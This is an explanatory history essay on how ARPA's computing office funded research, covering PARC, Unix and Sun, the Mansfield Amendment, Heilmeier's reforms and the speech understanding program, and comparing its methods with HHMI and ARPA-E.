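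A company also had reasons to keep its work secret. By about 1975 PARC had a set of rules, called Pup, for passing messages between different networks. Vinton Cerf at Stanford was then leading work on TCP/IP, the rules that the internet now uses, and invited people from PARC to his meetings. Xerox's lawyers let them attend but would not let them describe Pup. They could only point out problems with other people's suggestions, and eventually someone from Stanford guessed that they had already done the same work.

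Taylor concluded that Cerf and his collaborator Robert Kahn owed their fame to Xerox's lawyers. This is unfair, because they had published their basic design in 1974, and Taylor was not sure when Pup had started working. But the story does show a drawback of moving research into a company, since ARPA would have wanted its contractors to share Pup with Stanford.

### Other routes into industry

Time-sharing reached the market earlier. By 1967, according to the National Research Council, 20 firms were competing to sell time-shared computing in a business worth $20 million a year, an average of $1 million per firm and less than half of Project MAC's first contract. Some owed a lot to ARPA. Tymshare, for example, used the computer that Berkeley had designed. General Electric owed more to Dartmouth College, whose time-sharing system NSF had supported.

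MAC also influenced manufacturers that did not work with it. MIT had chosen General Electric over IBM to supply the computer for Multics because IBM would not modify its machines. MAC's early results helped convince IBM and others that they needed time-sharing products, and by the mid-1970s almost every new mainframe had time-sharing.

ARPA influenced Unix less directly. Kenneth Thompson and Dennis Ritchie were two of the Bell Laboratories researchers on Multics, an ARPA project. They took ideas from Multics but found it too complicated, so they wrote a much simpler system that could run on a cheap minicomputer. AT&T, which owned the laboratory, let universities have Unix for little money. With DARPA's support, Bill Joy and others at Berkeley extended it, especially for use on networks.

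Sun Microsystems combined several of these lines of work. Xerox gave Altos to Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. (Taylor remembered 18 for each university, while the National Research Council gives 10 for Stanford.) At Stanford they inspired Forest Baskett to propose a powerful computer for a single engineer or scientist, and DARPA paid for it. Baskett's student Andreas Bechtolsheim designed the hardware. Bechtolsheim at first planned to sell only circuit boards to other manufacturers, but decided to make complete machines when a competitor announced a similar computer. He started Sun with two business graduates in 1982, and Joy joined them, bringing his knowledge of Unix.

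DARPA then helped create Sun's market by giving universities money to buy such machines. These purchases made up 80 percent of Sun's sales in the first year. Sun later based its processors on a design by David Patterson's group at Berkeley, which DARPA had also funded. IBM had done the pioneering work on that type of processor but was slow to sell it because it feared losing mainframe sales, a worry that DARPA, as a government funder, did not have.

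### Where new PhDs went

Graduates increasingly took their training straight into companies. The National Research Council's counts of new PhDs' first jobs show how far this went in 25 years:

| | 1970 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 37 (36%) | 375 (48%) |
| Universities | 58 (56%) | 285 (37%) |
| All known jobs | 103 | 776 |

Industry's share was lower in 1975 than in 1970, so PARC's success in recruiting did not start an immediate rush out of universities. Universities hired almost five times as many new PhDs in 1995 as in 1970, even though their share fell. The table counts only first jobs, so it misses much of the movement described in this section. It leaves out Kay, who had already worked at Stanford when he joined PARC, and Thacker, who had no doctorate.

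### A chart of the traffic

In 1995 the National Research Council published a chart of how computing research had led to large industries. People call it the "tire tracks" diagram because of how it looks. The National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) has a recent version. Each field has a red track for university research, mostly federally funded, a blue track for company research and development, and a green line for products. Arrows between the tracks show where one influenced another. The history of Unix, for example, would go from red to blue, back to red at Berkeley, and then to green at Sun.

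In *The IT Innovation Ecosystem*, a set of lecture slides on the 2003 version of the chart, Lazowska (2004) counted 19 parts of the industry with sales of at least $1 billion a year. Federally funded research had contributed to all of them. He stressed that ideas and people went both ways between universities and companies, so the chart does not show a one-way pipeline. The National Research Council put the usual delay between the research and a billion-dollar industry at 10 to 15 years. Personal computers fit this fairly well if the count starts with the Alto. The computer scientist Mark Hill notes that the chart shows them passing $1 billion a year in the mid-1980s, about a dozen years after the Alto first ran. The delay was about 20 years if the count starts with Engelbart's first mouse, around 1964.

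The chart is good evidence that the computer industry did not develop by itself. It is weaker evidence for how much public money achieved, because its designers started with successful industries and looked for research that had contributed to them. Someone who started with all the research of 1965 would also find many projects that led to no industry. The chart also doesn't estimate how long companies would have taken to do the same work on their own, or separate ARPA's money from NSF's.

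The people who made the chart were not neutral either. The National Academies say supporters used it in presentations to Congress, and NSF paid for the 2020 edition. Robert Sproull, who had helped design a laser printer at PARC, served on the committee that drew it, and Ivan Sutherland was a reviewer. Both men knew the history well, but they had also spent much of their careers in the system that the chart is used to defend.

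### Didn't hobbyists make the personal computer?

Hobbyists and companies such as Apple largely deserve the credit many people give them for the early personal computers. Intel introduced the first commercial microprocessor, a processor on a single chip, in 1971, after a calculator company ordered a set of chips. Hobbyists began to build small computers around such chips in the mid-1970s. When McJones put the case for the hobbyists and companies to Taylor, Taylor asked, "What was their contribution?" McJones answered that they wanted to sell to a mass market, and that from about 1975 they developed hardware and software while driving down the price. By the time IBM introduced its PC in 1981, they had already created an industry.

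Taylor thought an Apple II could only run a spreadsheet. McJones corrected him, since it also had simple word processors, but a spreadsheet was already a good reason for a business to buy one. Dan Bricklin thought of the spreadsheet as a student at Harvard Business School, after he had worked on Project MAC. MAC had helped train him and the other man who wrote the program, but the National Research Council overstates its role by tracing the idea to two students who had worked on the project.

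ARPA's influence is much clearer in the next generation of personal computers. The IBM PC came with an operating system that people controlled by typing commands. Steve Jobs of Apple visited PARC in 1979, saw the Alto's windows and mouse, and asked Larry Tesler, who was demonstrating the machine, why Xerox was not marketing it. Tesler later joined Apple, which used many of the same ideas in the Lisa in 1983 and then in the Macintosh. Microsoft followed with Windows. It also hired Charles Simonyi, who had worked on the Alto's word processor, Bravo, and went on to develop Word.

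Without ARPA or PARC, people would probably still have had cheap computers by the early 1980s, but they might have waited years longer for computers that were easy to use and worked together on a network. Hobbyists contributed little to either, because the machines they could afford in 1975 had far too little memory for a screen like the Alto's.

### Why Xerox made so little from the Alto

Xerox earned little from the Alto, but it profited from PARC's work on laser printing. Gary Starkweather had been working on a laser copier at Xerox's laboratory near Rochester, where his boss thought the project was a waste of time. Taylor heard about Starkweather and had him brought to California to make a printer that a computer could control. According to Taylor, Xerox's laser printing business reached $1 billion a year and more than paid for all of PARC's research. The first laser printer at PARC used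 an Alto and an Ethernet, so Xerox also got some return from those.

Selling the computers was harder. In the late 1970s, PARC's researchers demonstrated the Alto to senior executives and their wives at a company meeting in Florida. Taylor watched secretly from behind a spotlight because Pake had not invited him. Afterward, Taylor said, the women sat down and tried the machines while the men stood against the wall. One explanation at the time was that the men saw typing as secretaries' work.

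Xerox finally introduced an office computer, the Star, in 1981. Taylor blamed its failure on poor training and on the sales staff. Xerox had asked its copier salesmen to switch to the Star, and the successful ones had no reason to. Others thought the designers had tried to do too much, which made it slow and expensive. Pake thought it had all come too early. Taylor dismissed this, pointing to companies that had succeeded with the same ideas, but the Star's price partly supports Pake's view. It cost more than $16,000, roughly ten times as much as the most basic IBM PC.

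Xerox's experience is therefore a poor argument against ARPA's research. The National Research Council explains that companies seldom pay for fundamental work because its results are too broad for one firm to keep to itself. In notes on the tire tracks chart, the University of Washington adds that companies involved early are not necessarily the ones that succeed commercially. Xerox's result was bad for its shareholders, but ARPA wanted the technology to spread and did not need to care which company sold it.

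Some of the people who had brought ARPA's ideas to Xerox later took them elsewhere. Taylor said that computing got less than a third of PARC's research money, although he thought it produced far more than the rest of PARC's research. In 1983 he resigned after a quarrel with PARC's new director, William Spencer, who had refused to let him give Boggs the raise he wanted. The Digital Equipment Corporation offered Taylor a new laboratory in Palo Alto and, before he had accepted, sent two men to help him look for a building. By January 1984, a dozen of his colleagues had left Xerox to join him.

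## Why did ARPA stop funding computing this way?

IPTO's early way of working ended gradually, as Congress, from 1969, then the Pentagon, and finally ARPA's own director demanded more military results from the research. The office itself lasted until 1986. The evidence for the worst year, 1975, is better than recollection because some of the messages Licklider sent to researchers at the time still exist.

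### Protest and the Pentagon's money

In the late 1960s students protested the Vietnam War and military research on their campuses. According to the National Research Council, they forced some universities to change their policies. Haigh, in his Communications of the ACM essay on artificial intelligence in the 1970s, describes programmers in Minsky's laboratory at MIT working behind locked doors and barricades.

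The leading researchers mostly defended taking military money. Minsky reportedly claimed that Defense Department money corrupted research less than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have. McCarthy grew up in a communist family and visited the Soviet Union five times in the 1960s, but he ran his laboratory on Pentagon money. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, later wrote that if the field had been a servant of the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master".

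Critics such as the historian Yarden Katz reply that artificial intelligence has consistently served militarism, whatever its researchers thought they were doing. Agre's remark doesn't really answer this, since a lenient funder may still get what it wants in the end. Minsky and McCarthy had also benefited from the arrangement, and anyone who refused military money on principle was unlikely to be working in their laboratories.

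### The Mansfield Amendment

Congress reacted to the unrest in two ways within two days. On November 18, 1969, it told universities to cut off NSF money for two years to any student or employee who had seriously disrupted a campus by disobeying its rules. The next day, the Mansfield Amendment became law as one sentence in *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which authorized that year's military spending. The amendment barred the Pentagon from spending this money on any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

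This was a hard test for IPTO. An official could argue that time-sharing would help commanders in general, but would have had trouble naming a specific operation that needed a theorem-proving program. Haigh explains that Congress worried about the military gaining too much power over university research. The amendment limited what the military could fund, but it also gave researchers who still wanted the money a reason to make their work more military.

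The strict wording lasted less than eleven months. In October 1970, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970) required only that a project have "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", and left the Secretary of Defense to judge whether it did. The law also stated the opinion that the government should spend more on basic research and route a larger share of that spending through NSF, but this statement did not change any funding.

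The National Research Council found that some program managers had expected that they would only need to rewrite their project descriptions to say more about applications, and that they were often right. But it concluded that the amendment, and the mood behind it, shortened how long military funders would wait for results. IPTO had at first classified all its computing research as basic. By the early 1970s, "exploratory development" made up more than half of its budget, and it accounted for most of the budget's growth after 1971. Some of this shift was presumably relabeling. However, two big engineering projects, the ARPANET and the ILLIAC IV supercomputer, took a significant part of the 1972 budget, so the office was already moving toward applications by its own choice.

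McCarthy noticed the change in about 1970. He told Aspray that officials began asking what he would do for them in the next two years, and claimed to have abolished robotics because they wanted "things that go bang". He carried on with robotics anyway. He thought the work ARPA supported "fluctuated much less than the doctrines", and that the researchers changed less often than the officials who funded them.

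Others lost more. McCarthy thought that SRI's work on a mobile robot, Shakey, had made a good start before ARPA "clobbered" it. Robert Fano told Aspray that the office had once considered training students one of its main purposes. By the mid-1970s, Fano said, it was paying for particular products and research programs, and any training was incidental. McCarthy had always hired students for specific projects, so he had less to lose from the change.

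The rising cost of the war also squeezed research budgets inside the Pentagon. Watergate, the 1973 oil crisis and concern about pollution had weakened public faith in government and science. In 1975, the Defense Department's support for mathematics and computer science fell to its lowest point in two decades. That total covers the whole department and both subjects, so it doesn't show how much IPTO lost, but 1975 was a bad year to defend research with no obvious military user.

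### Heilmeier's questions

George Heilmeier became DARPA's director around the start of 1975. He had invented a liquid crystal display at RCA, then supervised electronics and computing research from the Pentagon. In *DARPA Director George Heilmeier* (2007), he recalled that within a couple of weeks he thought he had made a big mistake, because the agency did not examine some of its science and technology deeply enough.

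He began to read every DARPA order before signing it, which some earlier directors had stopped doing, and to write comments on it. Heilmeier also made everyone answer a set of questions that he called the Catechism. In substance, they were:

- What are you trying to do? (Use no jargon.)
- How do people do it now, and what limits them?
- What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
- If it succeeds completely, how will it affect national security?
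- What are the risks, and how do you plan to reduce them?
- How long will it take, what will it cost, and what are the "midterm and final exams"?

These are sensible questions, but some of IPTO's best contractors would have had trouble answering the last one. Feigenbaum, for example, had been free to change subjects in the middle of a year, so a midterm evaluation might have covered work he had already dropped.

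The questions suited Heilmeier's own priorities better. He told the Secretary of Defense that DARPA would concentrate on six "silver bullets", including an aircraft that radar could hardly detect, better ways of finding submarines, and lasers in space. Each had to do something new, or do about ten times as much for the same price. Computing was on the list mostly as a means to other ends, such as predicting when an armored vehicle would break down.

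Heilmeier also objected to block funding. He said some universities felt entitled to DARPA's money, and one visitor had told him that his job was just to get the money to them, not to ask about results. He replied in effect that DARPA funded ideas, wherever they came from, rather than universities. This was a fair criticism of an office that had seldom added new contractors. When his interviewer asked how many projects had survived the questions, Heilmeier could not remember. He thought it better to ask how many had changed, but gave no number for that either.

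### Licklider in the middle

Licklider had returned to run IPTO in January 1974, a year before Heilmeier arrived. At first he could still recruit in the old way. Craig Fields, who later became the agency's director, recalled in *DARPA Director Craig Fields* that his friend Licklider simply asked him to come along and he "whimsically" agreed.

By the spring of 1975, Licklider was alarmed. He began a long message to the leading artificial intelligence researchers on Easter Sunday, added to it after a meeting with Heilmeier on Monday, and sent it on Wednesday, April 2. SAILDART (1975), an archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, has McCarthy's copy.

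Licklider thought that he and Heilmeier started from different assumptions. Licklider took it as an axiom that computers and communications were crucially important, and that a machine able to understand speech would have profound consequences for the military. Heilmeier wanted to know who in the Defense Department needed the work and would pay for it now. A colleague of Licklider's described their progress with Heilmeier as "slowly holding our own".

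ARPA had spent more than $50 million on basic research in artificial intelligence over more than a decade. Licklider wrote that when a director asked what national defense had gained from it, most people answered "I don't know" or even "nothing". IPTO could credit the research with much of time-sharing, methods of debugging programs, and systems such as Dendral that matched human experts in narrow fields. But Licklider believed that the questioners wanted to see intelligent weapons.

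After Monday's meeting, Licklider could say more definitely that Heilmeier would no longer fund artificial intelligence as open-ended research. Heilmeier wanted most of the work to test whether the field could already meet real military needs, and he wanted NSF or another agency to pay for more of the basic research. Some contracts would be extended by only about six months during the change, whereas Licklider had once tried to keep laboratories funded three years ahead.

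The total budget for artificial intelligence was not supposed to fall, but it now had to pay for applications too. If a program's budget is still $10 million but $3 million has to go to applications, its basic research loses 30 percent. This helps explain how researchers could experience the shift as a severe cut when the director regarded it as a change of direction.

Licklider considered whether to fight the change, contain it or join it. He decided that someone inside the agency could only "leave and fight or stay and join", and that leaving suddenly would harm the program. By Wednesday he was proposing to join. Under his plan, IPTO would bring in companies and military laboratories to turn research into working systems, and the universities would gain customers and learn from real tests. He hoped a few successes would increase the budgets for both research and its application.

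He also admitted that IPTO "is (and always has been) weak" in its connections with the rest of the Defense Department, and that basic research had probably been "playing so much to itself". In 1963 he had hoped that researchers, by solving their own problems, would produce what the military needed. Twelve years later he thought they had done so, but accepted that the office had done too little to get the military to use it.

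Allen Newell, who became an informal adviser to Licklider, told Norberg that the period was a continuous crisis. The ARPANET made it worse in one respect, because Licklider could now send Newell a message at 11 at night asking for help with testimony to Congress the next morning.

Licklider planned to go back to MIT in September and feared that Heilmeier would replace him with someone interested mainly in applications. According to Telepolis, Heilmeier chose Colonel David Russell, whom he thought he could work with. Newell said the appointment sent "shock waves" through the research community. He insisted that nobody had anything against Russell, but researchers did not know whether they could trust his scientific taste.

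### One proposal in August 1975

McCarthy's next proposal came under the new rules that summer. He received a first reaction to it on August 25. The message in the SAILDART file is unsigned, but it probably came from Licklider, because it was copied to him, as the Easter message had been.

Most of the news was bad. McCarthy had asked for considerably more than the office had budgeted, and one colleague's section was still too vague. Officials at DARPA's headquarters were also unwilling to "spend so much on Formal Reasoning", McCarthy's attempt to get computers to reason by logic. They thought that understanding mathematical proofs had little bearing on "tangible Defense problems". But the "reorientation" of the computer vision research looked very helpful. Two days later Russell wrote that a final decision would have to wait for a budget review with the director.

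McCarthy was used to little interference from ARPA. Now officials above IPTO were judging whether one of his subjects was worth the money, and he could not get an answer until the agency's director had reviewed the budget. The message also shows how researchers could adapt, though it is hard to tell whether Stanford had changed the direction of its vision research or only how it described the work.

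But headquarters had objected to the amount of funding and had not refused to fund formal reasoning altogether. In 1989 McCarthy still had a Formal Reasoning Group, with two or three research associates and several graduate students, and almost all its money came from DARPA. His case therefore supports his view that the doctrines changed more than the work.

### The speech program

The Speech Understanding Research program, which ran from 1971 to 1976, had the definite goals and final test that Heilmeier wanted, but it still lost its funding. It began as an attempt to revive speech recognition research, which had been discredited. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories had published a letter arguing, as Newell remembered it, that nobody in his right mind would work on the subject. Bell stopped its own research, and most other work stopped too.

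Roberts remembered the new program as his own plan, but Newell told Norberg that researchers from MIT and Lincoln Laboratory had talked Roberts into it at an investigators' meeting. Roberts thought the program was too big to start without outside support, so he asked Newell to chair a study of what was possible.

The study group set roughly 15 targets for a system to meet in five years. The main one was to understand connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and fewer than 10 percent errors. Several laboratories would build competing systems while others did supporting research. A steering committee, which included the competitors, visited every site and dropped the weaker systems halfway through. "We killed our friends," Newell said. Only the committee's "public members", who were supposed to be independent, took part in the final vote.

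Newell gave no exact cost. He recalled that speech researchers had been getting a couple of million dollars a year and that ARPA brought ten times as much, though he also mentioned $10 million. He can hardly have meant $20 million a year, since that would have been most of IPTO's 1971 budget of about $28 million. If he meant the total for the whole program, it cost between $2 million and $4 million a year.

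At the end, the committee tested each system against the targets. By Newell's account, two passed: Hearsay II and Harpy, both from Carnegie Mellon. He called the program "an absolutely fabulous success technically speaking". The written targets and common test make this claim better supported than most about IPTO's achievements. But Newell also worked at Carnegie Mellon. He was still counted as a public member, which he admitted was a little inconsistent, and he remembered bitter disputes about the results.

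The committee proposed another five years of work, but the money for it disappeared. Newell gave two explanations. In one, Heilmeier had thought the program a boondoggle from the beginning and finally killed it. In the other, a congressional staff member named Batista, a computer engineer who did not believe in software research, had cut a different DARPA program, and Heilmeier took half or more of the money for speech research to rescue it. Newell didn't know which mattered more.

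Licklider's Easter message partly supports both explanations. He wrote that Heilmeier had been "very cool" toward speech understanding until a few days earlier, and now wanted it only if the military had a clear use for it. Licklider also mentioned an important congressional staff member who seemed to oppose the software program. Heilmeier later promoted speech research at Texas Instruments, so he may have objected less to the subject than to paying for it without a military customer.

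Many speech scientists were not sorry to see the program end. They thought ARPA should have spent the money on the science of speech, and resented how much of it went to computer systems built by people they thought knew little about the subject. Some of the program's members complained afterward that they would have done better without the forced cooperation. Newell thought the program had succeeded largely because the competition kept them working toward the targets. DARPA tried the same method on automatic programming, in which computers would write software, and it failed. Newell thought this was because those researchers already had research of their own that they wanted to continue, whereas almost nobody in the speech program had been able to work on speech before.

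When the money ran out, BBN stopped its speech research, but Raj Reddy at Carnegie Mellon collected small amounts from other sources and kept going until larger funding returned in the 1980s. Newell attributed this to the lack of boundaries between projects there. Block funding had helped build that environment, and a contract for a single idea could not easily replace it.

### Did DARPA abandon what had worked?

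Telepolis argues that basic research stops being basic once someone directs it at an application. Robert Kahn, who ran IPTO from 1979 to 1985, gave the example of researchers who had little time to deliver a product. They built it around whatever parts they could buy at the time, and this changed the application itself. Kahn also recalled that the office started a program to develop new centers of excellence in computer science, but phased it out because of a decision to fund specific ideas instead.

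The National Research Council considers the change part of an organization's natural development. By the 1970s IPTO no longer had to persuade anyone that computing was a real subject, and it had a decade's worth of ideas to try on a large scale. The Council also suggests that Kahn turned the new conditions to the office's advantage. Newell remembered Kahn's time as one of fairly benign growth.

The results after 1975 suggest that DARPA kept funding good research. It supported the internet's basic protocols, Berkeley's version of Unix, the MOSIS chip service and the computer that became Sun's first product. All of these had intended users, and all came partly out of university laboratories. But DARPA largely stopped promising excellent laboratories reliable funding that they could spend as they chose. That did the most harm in subjects still far from practical use, such as the research behind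 Shakey, and it also hurt students who needed several years of support.

Heilmeier's complaint was also reasonable for a funder, as Licklider's admissions show. But counting military applications in 1975 was bound to undervalue the newest research. Computing research usually took 10 to 15 years to lead to a large industry, and Licklider had awarded his first contracts only 12 years before.

Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that the first "AI winter" never happened. Popular histories use the term for the years from 1974 to 1980, when money and faith in artificial intelligence supposedly collapsed. The ACM's artificial intelligence group kept gaining members through those years, much faster than the ACM as a whole, and American researchers founded their own association for the subject in 1979. Haigh suspects that a few famous laboratories suffered most of the damage, and that their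 members later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs.

Membership figures measure interest rather than money, so they can't show that those laboratories were well funded. But Licklider reported that total funding was to stay level, which suggests that even there, Heilmeier mainly wanted to redirect the money. Histories of the "winter" often begin with a 1973 British report by the mathematician James Lighthill, whose sponsors wanted a reason to stop funding a laboratory in Edinburgh. Licklider described Heilmeier's thinking at length and did not mention Lighthill's report. In a later Communications of the ACM column, Haigh dates the real winter to the collapse of a government-funded boom in expert systems in the 1980s.

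### The end of the office

DARPA helped to create that boom. In 1983 it began Strategic Computing, a large program inspired by Kahn. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, won support for it in Washington. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper used the three military applications named in the title to show politicians what they were paying for, and to steer IPTO's research in a direction he could explain to them. The program brought back money for computing, but on terms much closer to Heilmeier's than to those of 1963.

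Kahn left in September 1985. His successor, Saul Amarel, was an artificial intelligence researcher who had established the computer science program at Rutgers University (*Oral history interview with Saul Amarel*, 1989). Amarel wanted to combine IPTO with DARPA's Engineering Applications Office, and after several false starts he won approval in March 1986, according to SNAC.

The merger took effect that June. The new Information Science and Technology Office was responsible for both basic technology and its applications, and Amarel became its first director. Eleven years earlier, Licklider had sent him and other researchers the Easter message, which proposed bringing the two kinds of work together.

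## Which features of the patronage explain its results?

People who admired IPTO usually credit its able managers, block funding and long terms. It also concentrated its money on a few centers, had one broad aim and brought its contractors together. And it was lucky, because computers were getting cheaper, the Pentagon was rich, and few other funders were interested in the field. Anyone who wants to copy the office needs to know which of these causes mattered, but they can't learn this from IPTO's history alone, because it had all of them at once for most of the 1960s.

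### Why one success can't separate the causes

Counting luck, there are seven causes. Each could be present or absent, which makes 128 combinations, and IPTO's first decade shows the result of only one.

These features also depended on one another. Lawrence Roberts could judge laboratories by visiting them because he had a small number of large contracts. Licklider could commit money for three years because he trusted the people he had chosen. With a weaker manager, the same long contracts might have protected laboratories that did poor work.

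The 1970s provide a partial test. Licklider returned in 1974 to manage many of the same contractors, but he could not protect them after George Heilmeier became director. An able manager was evidently not enough without a boss who left him alone. However, Congress had also changed its demands by then, so the director was not the only difference.

Survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a method only by the cases that succeeded, is another problem. Suppose 20 funding offices each let one official choose projects, and another 20 use committees. Three of the first group do brilliantly and 17 waste their money, while all 20 offices with committees do moderately well. A historian who studied only the three successful offices would find that each relied on a single official and might recommend that approach. Historians became interested in IPTO largely because of what it achieved, so their accounts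 of it may be open to the same mistake.

The same bias can affect studies of IPTO's imitators. In *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones* (2018), Bonvillian called the DARPA model "a proven one", based on DARPA and its copies for energy and intelligence. He did not evaluate HSARPA, the homeland security copy, because a later relaunch had made it practically a new agency. Congress had authorized HSARPA in 2002, before either of the other copies. Many of its first staff came from DARPA and left in frustration because the government never set the agency up properly. Omitting HSARPA is reasonable when describing how such agencies work, but leaving out a failed start makes the model look more reliable than it has been.

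### What happens when scientists get more time?

Some other funders have used only a few of IPTO's methods, which makes the methods easier to tell apart. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, gives biologists long-term support but chooses them by peer review. ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version of DARPA, relies on expert managers but pays for fairly short projects.

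| Funder | Who chooses | What the money pays for | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPTO in the 1960s | One official, with the ARPA director's approval | A research group | Several years, often committed in advance |
| HHMI | Panels of scientists | One scientist, on any topic | Five years, renewable |
| ARPA-E | One official, after outside reviews | One described project | Two or three years |

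HHMI's first renewal review is lenient, and scientists who fail a review get about two more years of funding while they find other support. A standard NIH project grant ends if the researcher cannot renew it.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared HHMI's investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. It gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI investigators before their appointment, then compared how each group's work changed afterward. The HHMI investigators published 39 percent more papers than the comparison predicted, and nearly twice as many among the most-cited 1 percent. They were also more likely to move into new subjects.

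HHMI's scientists also wrote about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment, an increase roughly in line with their larger output. Azoulay told MIT News that to explore new directions, "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

The study by Azoulay and colleagues is the best evidence that a feature of IPTO's funding helps research, because it compares similar scientists funded on different terms. But HHMI also gave its scientists more money and prestige, so the length of the award may explain only part of the difference. The weighting could correct only for differences that Azoulay and colleagues could measure, and HHMI's panels may have chosen scientists who were about to do their best work anyway.

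The study also measured papers by individual biologists, while IPTO wanted working systems and a new field. Still, Edward Feigenbaum's freedom to change subjects halfway through a year closely resembled HHMI's terms, though Roberts' order that MIT stop working on compilers did not. Since HHMI used panels, its results don't support letting one official choose.

### Do expert managers choose better than reviewers?

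ARPA-E got its first money in 2009. Its program directors are technical experts who serve three years at a time. Each designs a program around a technical target, such as a much cheaper battery for electric cars, and recommends which proposals to fund. The agency's director nearly always agrees. Outside experts score every full proposal, but the program directors can ignore the scores.

In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) used the reviewers' scores to work out which proposals the reviewers alone would have funded. Their data covered 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. The battery program, for instance, funded 9 of 74 proposals, so they compared its choices with the 9 that had the highest average scores.

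They then looked at 165 finished projects, which had cost $393 million. The program directors had agreed with reviewers more often than chance would predict, but 55 percent of the projects would still have missed the cutoff on average scores alone. If the directors had chosen at random, the figure would have been closer to 69 percent.

Program directors tended to choose proposals that divided the reviewers. Suppose three reviewers score one proposal 3, 3.5 and 4 out of 5, and another 2, 3.5 and 5. Both average 3.5, but Goldstein and Kearney estimated that the second had about a 14 percentage point better chance of being funded. This result became uncertain when they left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, but the evidence that one enthusiastic reviewer helped a proposal became stronger. A hostile reviewer seemed to do it little harm.

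The program directors also favored proposals that reviewers called "creative". This fits the idea that they were looking for originality, but only 2 percent of the reviews used the word, and it was one of 15 words the study tested.

Low-scoring projects did about as well as the others. Of the finished projects, 45 percent had led to a publication, 42 percent to a patent application and 32 percent to some commercial progress, such as private investment. Three-quarters had achieved at least one of these. Projects below the reviewers' cutoff were 4 percentage points more likely to achieve at least one, but the margin of error ran from 10 points less likely to 18 points more likely.

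Goldstein and Kearney could not observe what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have achieved, which is the comparison that matters most. Even their oldest projects had begun only six years earlier, too recently to have changed how the country uses energy. Their results show that expert managers choose differently from reviewers without an obvious short-term cost. They don't show that the managers choose better. (Kearney was also an investor with a firm that supports some ARPA-E companies, as the paper discloses.)

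Peer review has some value too. Goldstein and Kearney cite an analysis of nearly 30 years of NIH grants, which found that proposals with better scores led to more papers and citations. Other researchers reanalyzed the data and found that this held only for the very best scores. Another study found that reviewers systematically marked down novel proposals. Reviewers may therefore be least useful for work like IPTO's early program, which had few precedents to judge it by.

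ARPA-E's managers can also change a project after it starts, and according to Physics Today, they can quickly end one that makes no progress. *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that managers often changed projects, especially the timetables, and reacted more to bad performance than to good. Projects that the managers had cut produced less than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. This suggests that managers could recognize failing work, though losing money and staff may also have reduced a project's output.

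IPTO had the power to stop projects but seldom used it on large programs, so ARPA-E's results support giving managers that power more than they support IPTO's habit of renewing the same groups.

### What did the 2026 evaluation find?

The National Academies published a new evaluation of ARPA-E in August 2026. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) reports that companies that won awards later had more patents and raised more money than unsuccessful applicants. *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) reports that ARPA-E had spent more than $4.2 billion on over 1,700 projects, and that at least 173 companies had been formed from them. Those companies had raised $15.2 billion from private equity investors.

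Grist reported that about 40 percent of awards also had a "crowding in" effect, in which other companies tried to replicate a technology after a start-up had shown it was feasible. This effect would make the agency more valuable than the results of the companies it funded suggest.

These figures show that an ARPA-E award is worth having, but they are weaker evidence for the agency's method. The evaluation compared winners with applicants that got nothing from ARPA-E, so it cannot separate the benefit of the method from the benefit of the money. The winners were also presumably better companies to begin with.

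A fairer test would compare ARPA-E with other funders in the same field. Goldstein and Kearney cite research in which ARPA-E projects did well on patents and publications compared with other Energy Department projects. This is encouraging, though the department's other programs often fund less risky work, so the comparison is inexact.

ARPA-E paid for the 2026 evaluation, and the National Academies disclosed that two committee members had conflicts of interest. One advised a firm that invests in clean energy technologies, including some that ARPA-E has funded, and the other supervised people funded by ARPA-E. The academies kept both because they could not find anyone with the same expertise and no conflict.

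The committee also noticed a change in who runs the programs. Lowry describes a shift toward people late in their careers and from national laboratories, and away from those who had worked only in industry. Most program directors had never worked at a start-up. The committee recommended deliberately hiring a wider range of people and rewarding them for taking risks. IPTO never had a reliable way to find good managers either.

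### Which version of the model should people copy?

The argument for crediting the managers rests partly on testimony. The Institute for Progress' *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (2022) cites former DARPA director Arati Prabhakar's view that the model works largely because the person who designs the research also controls the money. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) found three features that helped that agency: a director who gives program directors real power, program directors who can use it, and active management of projects.

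Fuchs pointed out in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* that DARPA has changed its aims and management repeatedly. Someone who copies "the DARPA model" could therefore be copying Ruina's agency or Heilmeier's.

Fuchs interviewed more than 50 people and focused on DARPA's microsystems office, which works on computer chips and similar devices. She found that its managers had kept a set of informal methods even as the agency changed. Before 2001, they brought leading academics together, gave some of them small amounts of money to explore a shared theme, and required them to attend workshops. The managers' support gave the theme credibility with other funders. After 2001, they used similar methods with companies, including invitation-only workshops for competitors.

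This is the best evidence from outside IPTO that meetings are an important part of the model. But Fuchs studied four technologies that mattered to the industry, and did not compare them with a similar group whose managers held no workshops.

Some earlier attempts at the model failed. From 1977 to 2000, the Energy Department's Advanced Energy Project Division, a small office, supported novel, high-risk research. The National Academies note that it remained firmly inside the department's structure, followed the ordinary civil service rules, and never achieved "transformational" results. ARPA-E has more independence and can hire outside those rules. The comparison is useful because both offices belonged to the same department, but they operated in different decades and ARPA-E had more money.

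The case of HSARPA suggests that experienced staff are not enough either. It had them, but its funding was limited and the new department around it was still getting organized. By contrast, Bonvillian thought DARPA succeeded partly because the United States already had strong universities and federal and company laboratories for it to work with.

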